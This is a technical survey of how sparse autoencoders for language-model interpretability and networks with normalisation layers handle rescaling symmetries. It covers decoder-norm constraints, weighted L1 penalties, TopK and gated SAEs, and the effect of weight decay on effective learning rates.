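A method from 2026 ties the encoder to the decoder more loosely. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require the inner product of each feature's encoder row e and decoder column d to equal one:

e · d = 1

They motivate this with the case of a single feature that reconstructs an input x perfectly without biases, so that x = (e · x)d. The input must then be a multiple of d, and substituting that multiple for x gives e · d = 1. They call this inner product the alignment score. In trained sparse autoencoders for three language models, they found one cluster of well-aligned features and another with scores near zero. For a feature in the second cluster, the direction that activates it is largely unrelated to the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

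The vectors e that satisfy the constraint for a given d form a hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space) perpendicular to d. Training adjusts a free vector z, and the method moves z along d until it reaches this surface:

e = z + αd, where α = (1 − z · d)/‖d‖²

For d = (1, 0) and z = (0.3, −0.577), the inner product is 0.3, so α is 0.7 and e = (1, −0.577). This is the first row of the untied encoder in the two-feature example, a row that strict tying rules out. Gradient descent updates z, the decoder and the biases as usual, and the constraint holds exactly after every step without an extra loss term or a new λ.

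The projection removes one degree of freedom per feature, the component of e along d. The components perpendicular to d remain free and can be large. For d = (1, 0), the row e = (1, −50) also satisfies the constraint, although it is almost perpendicular to d. The biases are free as well, so a feature with a very negative bias could still be dead.

Aligned training also still allows rescaling. If e · d = 1, then (e/100) · (100d) = 1, so the code can shrink a hundredfold while the decoder grows to match. Aligned training alone therefore does not fix an L1 penalty. Brzozowski and Chung weight each activation by the length of its decoder column, which makes the penalty independent of scale. The benefits they report come instead from preventing an encoder row and its decoder column from pointing in unrelated directions.

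The experiments compared aligned training with standard training on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and matched numbers of active features. In ReLU autoencoders with a dictionary of about 4,000 features, about 20% of the features were dead with standard training and almost none with aligned training. Aligned training also improved reconstruction for both models at all three dictionary sizes and all four penalty weights. On Gemma, with a dictionary of about 65,000 features, this advantage persisted at 500 million tokens. Strict tying also reduced dead features but made reconstruction worse.

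Aligned training also improved stability across seeds. When each decoder direction was matched to its nearest neighbour in an autoencoder trained from a different seed, aligned training gave a higher average cosine similarity from early on. Its advantage in separating concepts was less uniform. In a test that removes a misleading attribute, such as gender, from a classifier of professions, aligned training did better throughout on Pythia, but standard training was slightly ahead on Gemma when about 110 features or fewer were active.

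These measurements are stronger evidence than the alignment score. Before the constraint, the score correlated at 0.65 with whether a larger autoencoder found the same feature, and at 0.32 with an automated rating of interpretability. The constraint fixes the score at one for every feature, so it no longer distinguishes good features from bad ones.

### Tied embeddings in language models

"Tied weights" has another meaning in work on language models. The input embedding matrix gives each token a vector, and the output matrix converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Some models use one matrix for both, which saves 200 million weights if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each vector has 2,000 numbers. Sharing this matrix does not stop an internal code from shrinking, because there are many untied layers between the input and the output, and one can scale the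 code down while a later one scales it back up.

Tying the weights may still affect the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared Gemma 2, which shares the matrix, with Llama 3.1, which does not. They counted the features linked to a coherent group of tokens through the encoder and input embeddings, and those linked through the decoder and output matrix. In Gemma 2, both counts were high in the first and last layers and lower in between. In Llama 3.1, the input links were concentrated in the early layers and the output links in the late ones. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embeddings, though the two model families differ in many other ways.

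## Fixing the scale in sparse autoencoders

Most sparse autoencoders for language models have separate encoder and decoder weights, so designers need another way to stop the code from shrinking. They can fix the length of the decoder's columns, multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column, put weight decay on the decoder, or drop the L1 penalty and set the number of active features directly. All four work against rescaling, but weight decay also changes which codes the loss favours.

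### The loss, and rescaling one feature at a time

Many single neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responded to academic references, dialogue in English, web requests and Korean text. Their hypothesis is that a model gives each concept its own direction in the space of activations, and has more of these directions than neurons. They trained an SAE to find the directions. It approximates a vector of activations x by

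x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i

Here d_i is column i of the decoder matrix and gives the direction of feature i, f_i is the feature's activation, and b is a constant vector. The encoder computes f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + β_i) from a row of weights e_i and a bias β_i. In the run they studied most closely, 4,096 features described a layer of 512 neurons. With so many features, many combinations give nearly the same x̂, and the L1 penalty should select one with few active features. The activations are never negative, so their L1 is simply their sum, and the loss for one vector is

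L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

Each feature can be rescaled separately, as any ReLU unit can. Multiplying e_i and β_i by a positive number s and dividing d_i by s changes f_i to s·f_i and leaves x̂ the same. The feature is active on exactly the same inputs, because the sign of e_i · x + β_i does not change. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, make this point about the whole code, and the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes it separately for each decoder column.

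Because every feature has its own s, the penalty can become distorted well before it vanishes. Suppose two features each add a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction. If the first has a column of length 1, its activation is 2 and its penalty is 2λ. If the second has a column of length 10, its activation is 0.2 and its penalty is 0.2λ. The second feature therefore adds less to the loss, for a reason unrelated to sparsity.

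### Unit-norm decoder columns

Bricken and colleagues required every d_i to have length 1. This leaves s = 1 as the only possible rescaling. The constraint does not limit what the autoencoder can compute, because any SAE with non-zero columns can be rescaled to have unit columns without changing its output. The activation f_i now equals the length of the vector that the feature adds, so the right λ depends on the scale of the data. The ordinary trade-off between the L1 penalty and reconstruction error remains.

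A gradient step usually changes a column's length, so training has to restore it. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, divides each column by its length after every step of the optimiser Adam. Adam is a form of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, and this interacts badly with rescaling the columns.

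Suppose a column is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the downhill direction is (2.6, 4.3), which is 5d plus 0.5 times the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). Rescaling d to unit length after the step cancels the part along d, so d should turn towards (−0.8, 0.6). But Adam's first step has the same size in every coordinate, so it moves d along (1, 1), and after rescaling d has turned slightly the wrong way. If the training code removes the part of the gradient along d before the Adam step, the remaining downhill direction is (−0.4, 0.3). Adam then moves d along (−1, 1), which turns it the right way.

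The gradient component along d_i does not average out over training. Once the encoder's scale has settled, slightly increasing f_i would lower the error exactly as fast as it raised the L1 penalty. Lengthening d_i changes the reconstruction in the same way without raising the penalty. The loss therefore has a slope of −λa along the column, where a is the feature's mean activation. If nothing held the column's length fixed, this slope would start a drift towards longer columns and smaller activations.

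*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to divide each decoder column by its length to get u, replace the gradient g with g − (g · u)u, and set the column to u. Another option is to do the division inside the network, so that the decoder always uses a normalised copy of the stored column. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) does this, expressly to prevent rescaling from minimising the L1 penalty. The gradient with respect to the stored column is then automatically perpendicular to that column.

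Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention, but do not use, a looser constraint that allows columns of length at most 1. This is enough to stop the autoencoder from reducing the sparsity penalty indefinitely by shrinking activations and lengthening columns. The column for a useful feature will still grow to length 1, because a longer column permits a smaller activation, while the column for a useless feature can stay short, which makes that feature easier to spot.

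### Weighting each activation by its decoder norm

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped the constraint and changed the penalty to

λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

where ‖d_i‖ is the length of column i. Rescaling multiplies f_i by s and divides ‖d_i‖ by s, so the product stays the same. A feature with activation 0.02 and a column of length 100 costs 2λ, just as it would with activation 2 and length 1.

The new loss is equivalent to the unit-norm loss, in that both have the same lowest value and the same reconstructions reach it. Any SAE with non-zero columns can be converted to one with unit columns by multiplying e_i and β_i by ‖d_i‖ and dividing d_i by ‖d_i‖. The reconstruction stays the same and each activation becomes f_i‖d_i‖, so the plain L1 of the new SAE equals the weighted L1 of the old one. Conversely, an SAE with unit columns has the same loss under both formulas. A column of length zero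 adds nothing to the reconstruction or the penalty, like a feature that is never active. Anthropic applies this rescaling after training to simplify its analysis.

Training can still differ under the two losses. A step of fixed size turns a column of length 0.1 about ten times as far as a column of length 1, so a feature's scale affects how fast it learns even though it no longer affects the loss. Anthropic started its columns at lengths between 0.05 and 1 and called the new penalty probably its most important change since 2023. Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. The team also changed several other things and did not test each one, so the improvement is not clear evidence for this penalty over unit-norm columns.

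With the scale fixed, λ controls sparsity again. In Anthropic's runs on a one-layer model with 131,072 features, raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 reduced the average number of active features from 100 to 39 to 20. The normalised squared error rose from 3.1% to 6.6% to 13.1%.

The remaining drawback is that raw activations have no common unit until someone converts them. This matters when researchers add a multiple of d_i to a model's activations to change its behaviour. According to the survey, a coefficient of one may produce interventions of different strength in two dictionaries.

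Brzozowski and Chung chose the weighted penalty for their aligned training because it needs no constrained optimiser. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) kept the weighting but replaced the sum by

λ Σ_i tanh(4 f_i ‖d_i‖)

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a feature that adds a vector of length 1 incurs a penalty of 0.999λ, and one that adds a vector of length 2 incurs hardly any more. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, rescaling would reduce this penalty as easily as it reduces L1, since an activation of 0.01 would incur only 0.04λ. The same recipe gives each feature a learned threshold and estimates the threshold's gradient from inputs that fall within a fixed-width window around it. Shrinking a feature brings more inputs into that window, so the estimated gradient depends on scale even though the loss does not.

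### Weight decay on the decoder

Lu and colleagues write the standard SAE loss with an extra term, μ times the sum of the squared decoder weights, which stops the decoder from growing. They regard fixed column lengths and TopK as alternatives that only replace one hyperparameter with another. A short calculation shows how weight decay differs from these alternatives.

Let a be a feature's mean activation and c the squared length of its column. After rescaling by s, the feature contributes λas to the L1 term and μc/s² to the weight decay. The reconstruction does not depend on s, so the optimum has whatever s minimises

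λas + μc/s²

The slope is zero when s³ = 2μc/(λa). Substituting this value gives a minimum of

1.89 (λ²μ)^(1/3) (a²c)^(1/3)

where 1.89 stands for 3 divided by the two-thirds power of 2. The escape is closed, because the second term grows without bound as s shrinks. But a²c is the square of a√c, the mean activation times the column length, which is the quantity that Anthropic's penalty adds up. Weight decay and L1 together charge each feature for the two-thirds power of that quantity.

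The table shows the effect for λ = 0.1, μ = 0.0001 and c = 1. With unit-norm columns and no weight decay, every entry in the last column would be 0.1.

| Mean activation a | Best s | Total cost | Cost per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.0189 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.0041 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.00088 | 0.088 |
| 0.001 | 1.26 | 0.00019 | 0.19 |

The combined penalty per unit of activation is ten times as high for a rare feature as for one that is a thousand times more active. Suppose a feature that is active at strength 1 on every input is split into two features that point the same way, each active at strength 1 on a different half of the inputs. The number of active features per input and the plain L1 penalty stay the same, but the combined penalty rises by 26%. The combined penalty therefore favours a smaller dictionary, which is different from having few active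 features on each input. Its strength is also harder to set, because multiplying λ by 8 only multiplies the penalty by 4.

Weight decay can remove many features from a dictionary even without an L1 penalty. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features, trained on activations from the small language model Pythia-70M. The decoder columns had length 1, so the sum of their squared weights was constant and the penalty affected only the encoder. Only 1,699 features survived in the run with 40 active features per input. The share of surviving features that matched across random seeds rose from below 2% to about 35%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare the result with an unpenalised SAE of that size.

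### Choosing the active features directly

TopK takes L1 out of the loss altogether. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, keep only the k largest activations:

f = TopK(W(x − b)), L = ‖x − x̂‖²

With TopK, shrinking the code no longer lowers the loss, because the loss contains only the reconstruction error. Scaling all the activations by a common factor is harmless, but scaling them by different factors can change which features are among the k largest. Suppose k = 1 and two features have activations 3 and 2, with decoder columns of length 1 and 5. TopK keeps the first, which adds a vector of length 3, and discards the second, which would have added one of length 10. If all columns have length 1, TopK ranks features by the size of their contributions. Gao and colleagues still normalise the columns after each step and remove the gradient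 along them, even though their loss has no L1 penalty.

On GPT-2 small activations, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. Its drawbacks are that k must be chosen in advance and is the same for every input, and that features tend to die. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. Gao and colleagues used tied initialisation and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. With both measures, 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4 activations.

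A fixed k does not guarantee meaningful features either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space, but it would have no interesting structure.

The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues keeps L1 but applies it only to the gate, the part of the encoder that decides which features are active. A separate path computes how strong they are. A feature is active whenever its gate value is positive, so training could lower the L1 penalty by shrinking the gate values to a hundredth of their size without changing the output. To prevent this, the loss includes a second reconstruction, which the decoder produces from the positive gate values and which gets worse if they shrink. The decoder cannot compensate by scaling up, because its columns have length 1 and the gradient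 from this reconstruction does not reach it. The second reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by 50%. In typical settings, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs for a similar reconstruction.

### Penalising the whole map

The contractive penalty has a counterpart that is free of scale by construction. Alain and Bengio define the reconstruction-contractive autoencoder, which penalises the derivatives of the complete map r from input to reconstruction:

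L = E[ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂r/∂x‖² ]

E denotes the average over the data, and the last norm is the sum of the squared entries of r's Jacobian. Rescaling changes neither term, and the same is true of the penalty on the whole reconstruction that Rifai, Muller and colleagues considered. For small σ, the noise in the equivalent denoising task has variance σ². If r can be any smooth function, the best one moves each point slightly towards denser data, by σ² times the gradient of the data's log probability density. This result depends only on r, so it holds however r is split between an encoder and a decoder.

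For data along one direction with variance v and reconstruction r(x) = qx, the loss is v(1 − q)² + σ²q², which is lowest at q = v/(v + σ²). With σ² = 0.1, q is 0.91 for variance 1 and 0.29 for variance 0.04. With tied weights and the encoder penalty at λ = 0.1, q is zero for variance 0.04, whereas the penalty σ²q² only shrinks it.

However, this penalty depends only on r, not on the code that produces it. An encoder that copies its input and one that rotates it by 45 degrees have the same r if each has an exact decoder, so they receive the same penalty even when one code is sparser. Anthropic's weighted L1 avoids both this problem and the scaling problem. It equals Σ‖f_i d_i‖, the summed lengths of the vectors that the features add to the reconstruction. Rescaling does not change these vectors, but they depend on how the code divides the reconstruction among features.

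### Cosine scores and a missing scale

Designers can also fix too much. Many language models apply RMSNorm, which divides an activation vector by its root-mean-square size before each layer reads it, so the later layers see mainly its direction. A standard SAE encoder computes e_i · x, which grows with the length of x. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace this product with

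g ‖x‖^α cos(x, e_i) + β_i

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and g and α are learned. With α = 1 the score is an ordinary inner product with a unit encoder row, and with α = 0 it ignores the length of x. Naihin and Stambler use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, here 80 per token on average.

Their first version had α = 0 and no g. Each feature's activation was at most 1 and each decoder column had length 1, so 80 active features could produce a vector of length at most 80, not counting the bias. At layer 27 of the language model Qwen3-8B, a typical activation vector has a length of about 407. The table compares short runs of 5 million tokens at that layer. "Length restored" means that the network rescales the reconstruction to the length of the input.

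| Decoder columns | Scale | Variance explained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1 | None | 0.9% | 97% |
| Length 1 | One learned g | 44.9% | 76% |
| Free | None | 8.2% | 88.5% |
| Free | Length restored | 55.0% | 0% |

Naihin and Stambler attribute the failure to the mismatch in length, which dominated the error and left most features with almost no gradient. In the third row, the free decoder could have grown to make up the difference, but it did not do so within this short run. Training therefore does not always reach a rescaling in time, even when the weights allow it.

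The problem disappeared when α was also learned. At layer 18, after 500 million tokens, α settled at 0.26, no features were dead, and the SAE explained 76.9% of the variance, against 77.0% for the standard encoder. The best single feature classified examples from eight labelled datasets with 80.8% accuracy on average, compared with 66.7% for the standard encoder. The advantage did not extend to sentiment, or to the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, a different kind of normalisation.

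Giving each feature its own α let the features' scales vary freely again, which was harmful. At layer 27, with 50 million tokens, features with a growing α raised the threshold that all the others had to pass. About 43,000 of the 65,536 features died within 500 steps, and 83% were dead by the end. When Naihin and Stambler made each α the sum of a shared value and an individual offset, the scales rose together early in training, and 0.4% of features were dead.

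## Weight decay and activation penalties in networks with normalisation

A normalisation layer divides activations by a measure of their own size, which cancels any rescaling of what comes before it. Training can therefore lower a penalty on that scale without changing anything after the layer. In a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, shrinking the code requires the decoder to grow by the same factor to preserve the reconstruction.

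### Weight decay before a normalisation layer

Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, is usually meant to favour simpler functions. Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from a unit's weighted input w · x and then divides by the standard deviation, so weighted inputs of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If w shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the weighted inputs become 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, but the normalised values stay the same.

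The task loss therefore satisfies T(αw) = T(w) for every positive α, while the penalty λα²‖w‖² tends to zero with α. This meets the condition under which a larger λ does not help. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that L2 has "no regularizing effect" when combined with normalisation. In a ReLU network, the next normalisation layer also cancels the scale of a layer's learned gain. Only the scale of parameters after the last normalisation, including that layer's own gain, still affects the task loss.

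In practice, the layer adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this constant dominates once the variance falls below it. With the standard value of 0.00001, activations with a root-mean-square size of 0.01 have a size of 0.95 after normalisation, but those of size 0.003 are normalised to 0.69 and those of size 0.0003 to 0.09. Shrinking activations from size 1 to about 0.01 therefore barely changes the layer's output.

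### The effective learning rate

Weight decay still affects training, because the gradient depends on the scale of the weights even though the loss does not. Differentiating T(αw) = T(w) with respect to w gives

∇T(αw) = ∇T(w)/α

Suppose w = (1, 0), the gradient has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to w, and the learning rate η is 0.1. One step turns w by 2.9 degrees. If w = (10, 0), the gradient is a tenth as long and w is ten times as long, so one step turns w by only 0.029 degrees. Only the direction of w affects the output, so van Laarhoven defines the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖². Weight decay raises this rate by shrinking the weights.

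The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is always perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras each step lengthens w. If G is the length of the gradient at ‖w‖ = 1, a step adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm. Weight decay multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step, which removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two effects balance when

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ), and then η/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ)/G

With G = 1, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the norm settles at 3.16 and the effective learning rate at 0.01. Quadrupling λ doubles the effective rate. Without weight decay, the norm keeps growing. In this model, if the norm starts at 1, the effective rate falls from 0.1 to about 0.007 after 10,000 steps. Van Laarhoven's table gives the equilibrium rate as √(η/λ). This must be a slip, because dividing η by a squared norm proportional to √(η/λ) gives a rate proportional to √(ηλ).

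His experiments agree with the corrected form. He trained a network with four convolutional layers and batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 over a grid of η and λ values. The best η was proportional to 1/λ for SGD, which keeps ηλ constant, and to 1/√λ for Adam, for which the theory predicts a different exponent than for SGD. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect on the test error except at very large values of λ.

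A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street tested whether the L2 penalty's whole benefit could come from its effect on the learning rate. Removing the penalty from the convolutional layers of ResNet-20, an image classifier, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 91% to 89.5%. Still without the penalty, the researcher raised those layers' learning rate during training so that the size of the steps relative to the weights matched the original run. The final accuracy returned to the baseline, although the weights had grown to extreme values. This is good evidence that the benefit did not come from keeping the weights small, though it comes from one small network.

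### The view in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models supports the same account. At equilibrium, the step size relative to the weights is √(2ηλ), which does not depend on G. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) points out that weight decay therefore brings all normalised layers to the same ratio of gradient to weight, so one learning rate can serve them all. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, describe weight decay as mainly a second learning-rate setting. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay directly to the weights, the equilibrium weight norm is proportional to √(η/λ) and the relative step to √(ηλ). A common rule lowers η as a network gets wider, so that engineers can tune it on a narrow network and reuse the result. Kosson and colleagues found that this rule worked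 well in LLaMA models when they raised λ to keep ηλ constant, but poorly when they left λ unchanged.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that fixing the norms of weight matrices improved training more than weight decay did, which suggests that the benefit of weight decay does not come from making weights small. Their method, Hyperball, keeps the norm of each weight matrix and of each update constant. They combined it with Muon, an optimiser that makes the directions within each update orthogonal. At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW needed 20–30% more training text to match Muon with fixed norms, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. They caution that many weight matrices in language models are only approximately scale-invariant, and they leave embeddings and gains free because their norms can carry information.

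Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism more directly in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*. They trained a language model with 162 million parameters and applied weight decay for the first 320 of 3,200 updates. The final prediction loss was 0.0171 nats lower than without decay. They then trained networks with fixed weight norms and matched the relative step sizes to those recorded in one of the two runs. Steps from the early-decay run gave a loss 0.022 to 0.023 nats lower than steps from the run without decay, although no weights had shrunk. Most of this gain came from the larger steps after the decay had ended.

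The effects of weight decay can take a long time to appear. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using decay for only the first 44% of training made the loss 0.26 nats higher than without decay at the point when decay stopped, but 0.0275 nats lower at the end of training. Weight decay can thus improve the final model without the penalty selecting simpler functions. Van Laarhoven's result concerns which functions the penalty favours, not which one training finds, because a different learning rate can still lead training to a different function.

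### Penalties on activations

Activations before a normalisation layer can also be rescaled without changing the layer's output. In most language models, each block reads a normalised copy of a running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to the stream. If the initial embeddings and every block's output shrink by a factor of s, the whole stream shrinks by the same factor. The normalised copies stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions, but a penalty on the squared size of the stream falls by a factor of s².

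A penalty on the squared distance between two activations has the same problem. Designers might use one to make a network respond similarly to two versions of an input. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and (4, 3), so their squared distance is 2. Shrinking both to a tenth of their size lowers it to 0.02. But RMSNorm turns both the original and the shrunken pair into (0.85, 1.13) and (1.13, 0.85), so later layers receive activations with a squared distance of 0.16 in either case.

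Applying the distance penalty after the normalisation fixes this, because for RMSNorm the penalty then equals 2d(1 − cos), where d is the number of activations and cos is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The penalty has to come before the learned gain, since otherwise the network can lower it by shrinking the gain and compensate with larger weights in the next layer. A penalty on size is useless at this point, because RMSNorm gives every vector the same length.

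Another option is to penalise activation vectors for departing from a fixed size. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026) use the penalty (‖h‖ − √d)²/d, which rises to 1 as the activation vector h shrinks to zero. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97, where networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With this penalty, a network began to generalise after about 2,460 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 15,000 with a plain penalty on squared size and 15,540 with strong weight decay. All three methods reached 100% test accuracy.

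Peter Lai trained a small GPT-2 and SAEs together on Shakespeare, one character at a time. The model had four layers and a stream of width 64. Lai placed an SAE before and after every block and added the SAE losses to the prediction loss, so that the model would learn activations that are easier to describe with few features. But shrinking the stream also lowers the SAE's reconstruction error and L1 penalty, even if the activations become no easier to describe. To prevent this shrinkage, Lai divided the reconstruction loss by the length of the activation vector.

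Dividing the reconstruction loss by the stream's length may only weaken the incentive to shrink the stream. If the loss is a squared error, shrinking the stream by a factor of s reduces it by a factor of s², so the loss still falls by a factor of s after the division. The L1 penalty also falls by a factor of s if the decoder columns have a fixed length. Dividing the squared error by the squared length and the L1 penalty by the length would remove the incentive.

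However, the benefit Lai reports does not depend on scale. He trained new SAEs on the finished models and measured how much the prediction loss rose when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the real activations. With about 50 active features, the loss rose less in the jointly trained models on most layers, averaged over ten pairs of models. Shrinking the stream alone cannot explain this improvement, because it changes neither the number of active features nor the prediction loss.

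### Small weights and small activations

Weight decay does not necessarily produce small activations. In *AL2*, El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020) trained image classifiers on MNIST with 75% of the labels replaced by wrong ones, and measured the size of the activations in the last layer before the classifier's final linear layers. After 700 epochs, it was 119.1 with no regularisation, 107.8 with weight decay, 11.5 with batch normalisation and 1.9 with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They call the weak effect of weight decay counter-intuitive, but they chose its strength, λ, for accuracy, and a stronger penalty might have shrunk the activations more.

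AL2 is a penalty on the size of these activations, with a weight that grows from 0.01 to about 3,000 over the 700 epochs. The final layers could have grown to compensate, but they evidently did not fully compensate. Without AL2, the network memorised the wrong labels and its training loss fell to 0.00. With AL2, the loss stayed at 2.08, close to the 2.21 of a classifier that identifies every true digit and accounts for the rate of wrong labels but memorises nothing. AL2 also raised test accuracy from 26% to 68%. Training can therefore leave an available rescaling largely unused, and an activation penalty can then work as intended.

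Weight decay has a clearer effect on activations in transformers, where normalisation leaves the scale of the residual stream unconstrained. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) continued training from a checkpoint near the peak of activation size. The median activation fell by 11% with weight decay at a constant learning rate, but kept rising without weight decay. They also explain that this scale hardly affects predictions but matters in training, because the gradient passing back through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the size of the activations entering it. A penalty that shrinks the stream should therefore increase the gradients reaching earlier layers, much as weight decay raises the effective learning rate.

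### Balanced weights and sparsity

Without a normalisation layer, L2 can restrict the function, provided that it covers the weights on both sides of a unit. Take a linear unit with incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂, whose product β determines its contribution to the output. Because (|w₁| − |w₂|)² is never negative,

w₁² + w₂² ≥ 2|w₁w₂| = 2|β|

For a fixed product β = w₁w₂, the L2 penalty w₁² + w₂² is at least 2|β|, and it reaches this minimum when |w₁| = |w₂|, as in linear autoencoders with a penalty on both layers. For β = 1, the weights (1, 1) have a penalty of 2, while (0.1, 10) have a penalty of 100.01. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to show that L2 breaks the rescaling symmetry and favours balanced weights. For a ReLU unit with several inputs, the length of the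 incoming weight vector replaces |w₁|.

Once the weights are balanced, the loss is T + 2λ|β|, so a squared penalty on the weights acts as an L1 penalty on their product. The table compares this L1 penalty with ridge regression, which puts a squared penalty on β itself. The task loss is (a − β)², where a is the value that fits the data exactly, and λ = 0.3.

| Best fit a | β with L2 on both weights | β with ridge |
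|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |

Ridge shrinks every value in proportion and never reaches zero, whereas L2 on both weights shrinks each value by λ and sets small ones to exactly zero. In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, Ziyin (2024) proves more generally that, for a large class of symmetries, weight decay above some finite strength forces the weights into a symmetric arrangement. For rescaling symmetry, this means that both weights of the unit are zero.

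The L2 penalty does not always reduce the number of units. A ReLU unit with input and output weights of 1 has a penalty of 2. Two identical units with all four weights at about 0.707 compute the same function together and have the same total penalty. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, L2 removes the freedom to rescale weights, but units can still be reordered or split into several copies.

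### Is weight decay ineffective in deep networks?

Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the same rescaling symmetry and call weight decay "ineffective" for deep networks. They consider ReLU networks without normalisation, in which scale can shift from one layer to another. Let n be the number of weight layers and P the product of their norms. The lowest L2 penalty over all ways of dividing the scale between layers is

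n P^(2/n)

For two layers, this minimum is 2P, which is the balanced-weights result applied to whole layers. In a deeper network, doubling one layer's weights raises the minimum by a smaller percentage, 15% for ten layers and 3% for fifty. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that weight decay hardly limits a deep network's complexity.

The percentage is misleading, however, because the minimum grows with the number of layers. Training trades off the absolute increase, shown here before multiplication by λ, against the task loss.

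| Layers | Increase as P goes from 1 to 2 | Increase as P goes from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 198 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 10.1 |

Raising the product of norms, P, from 1 to 2 adds almost as large a penalty in a fifty-layer network as in a ten-layer one. For large P, the penalty is much weaker in deep networks, where it grows roughly with the logarithm of P. Weight decay therefore still penalises large products of norms in deep networks, but only weakly.

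Liu and colleagues replace it with a penalty on P² plus an L1 penalty on each layer's normalised weights, neither of which changes when scale shifts between layers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 90.72% to 91.06% for one architecture and from 92.22% to 92.45% for another. The gains are small, and the L1 term may account for part of them.

Kobialka and colleagues thus agree with Liu and colleagues on the algebra. They use it to show that, among the weights that produce a given function, L2 selects the balanced ones. Liu and colleagues study how strongly the penalty discourages larger functions, which depends on depth. Both arguments assume that the task loss determines the product of the weights. Van Laarhoven's networks do not meet this condition. If a normalisation layer follows the ReLU units, all their products β can shrink together without changing the output, and the sparsity penalty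 becomes ineffective, as L1 does on a freely scaled code.

### Flatness under rescaling

Researchers often take a flat minimum, around which the loss rises slowly, as a sign that a network will do well on new data. In 2017 Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling the weights can change common measures of flatness without changing the function. For T = (1 − uw)², the largest curvature at a perfect fit is 2(u² + w²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (0.1, 10).

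A penalty on this curvature would still have a proper minimum, because it is twice the L2 penalty and so favours balanced weights. The penalty would be degenerate, however, for weights that feed into a normalisation layer. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) prove in *Weight-norm Criticality* that multiplying such weights by α divides the curvature with respect to them by α². Training could therefore make the minimum look arbitrarily flat by enlarging the weights. Multiplying the curvature by the squared norm of the weights gives a measure that this rescaling does not change.

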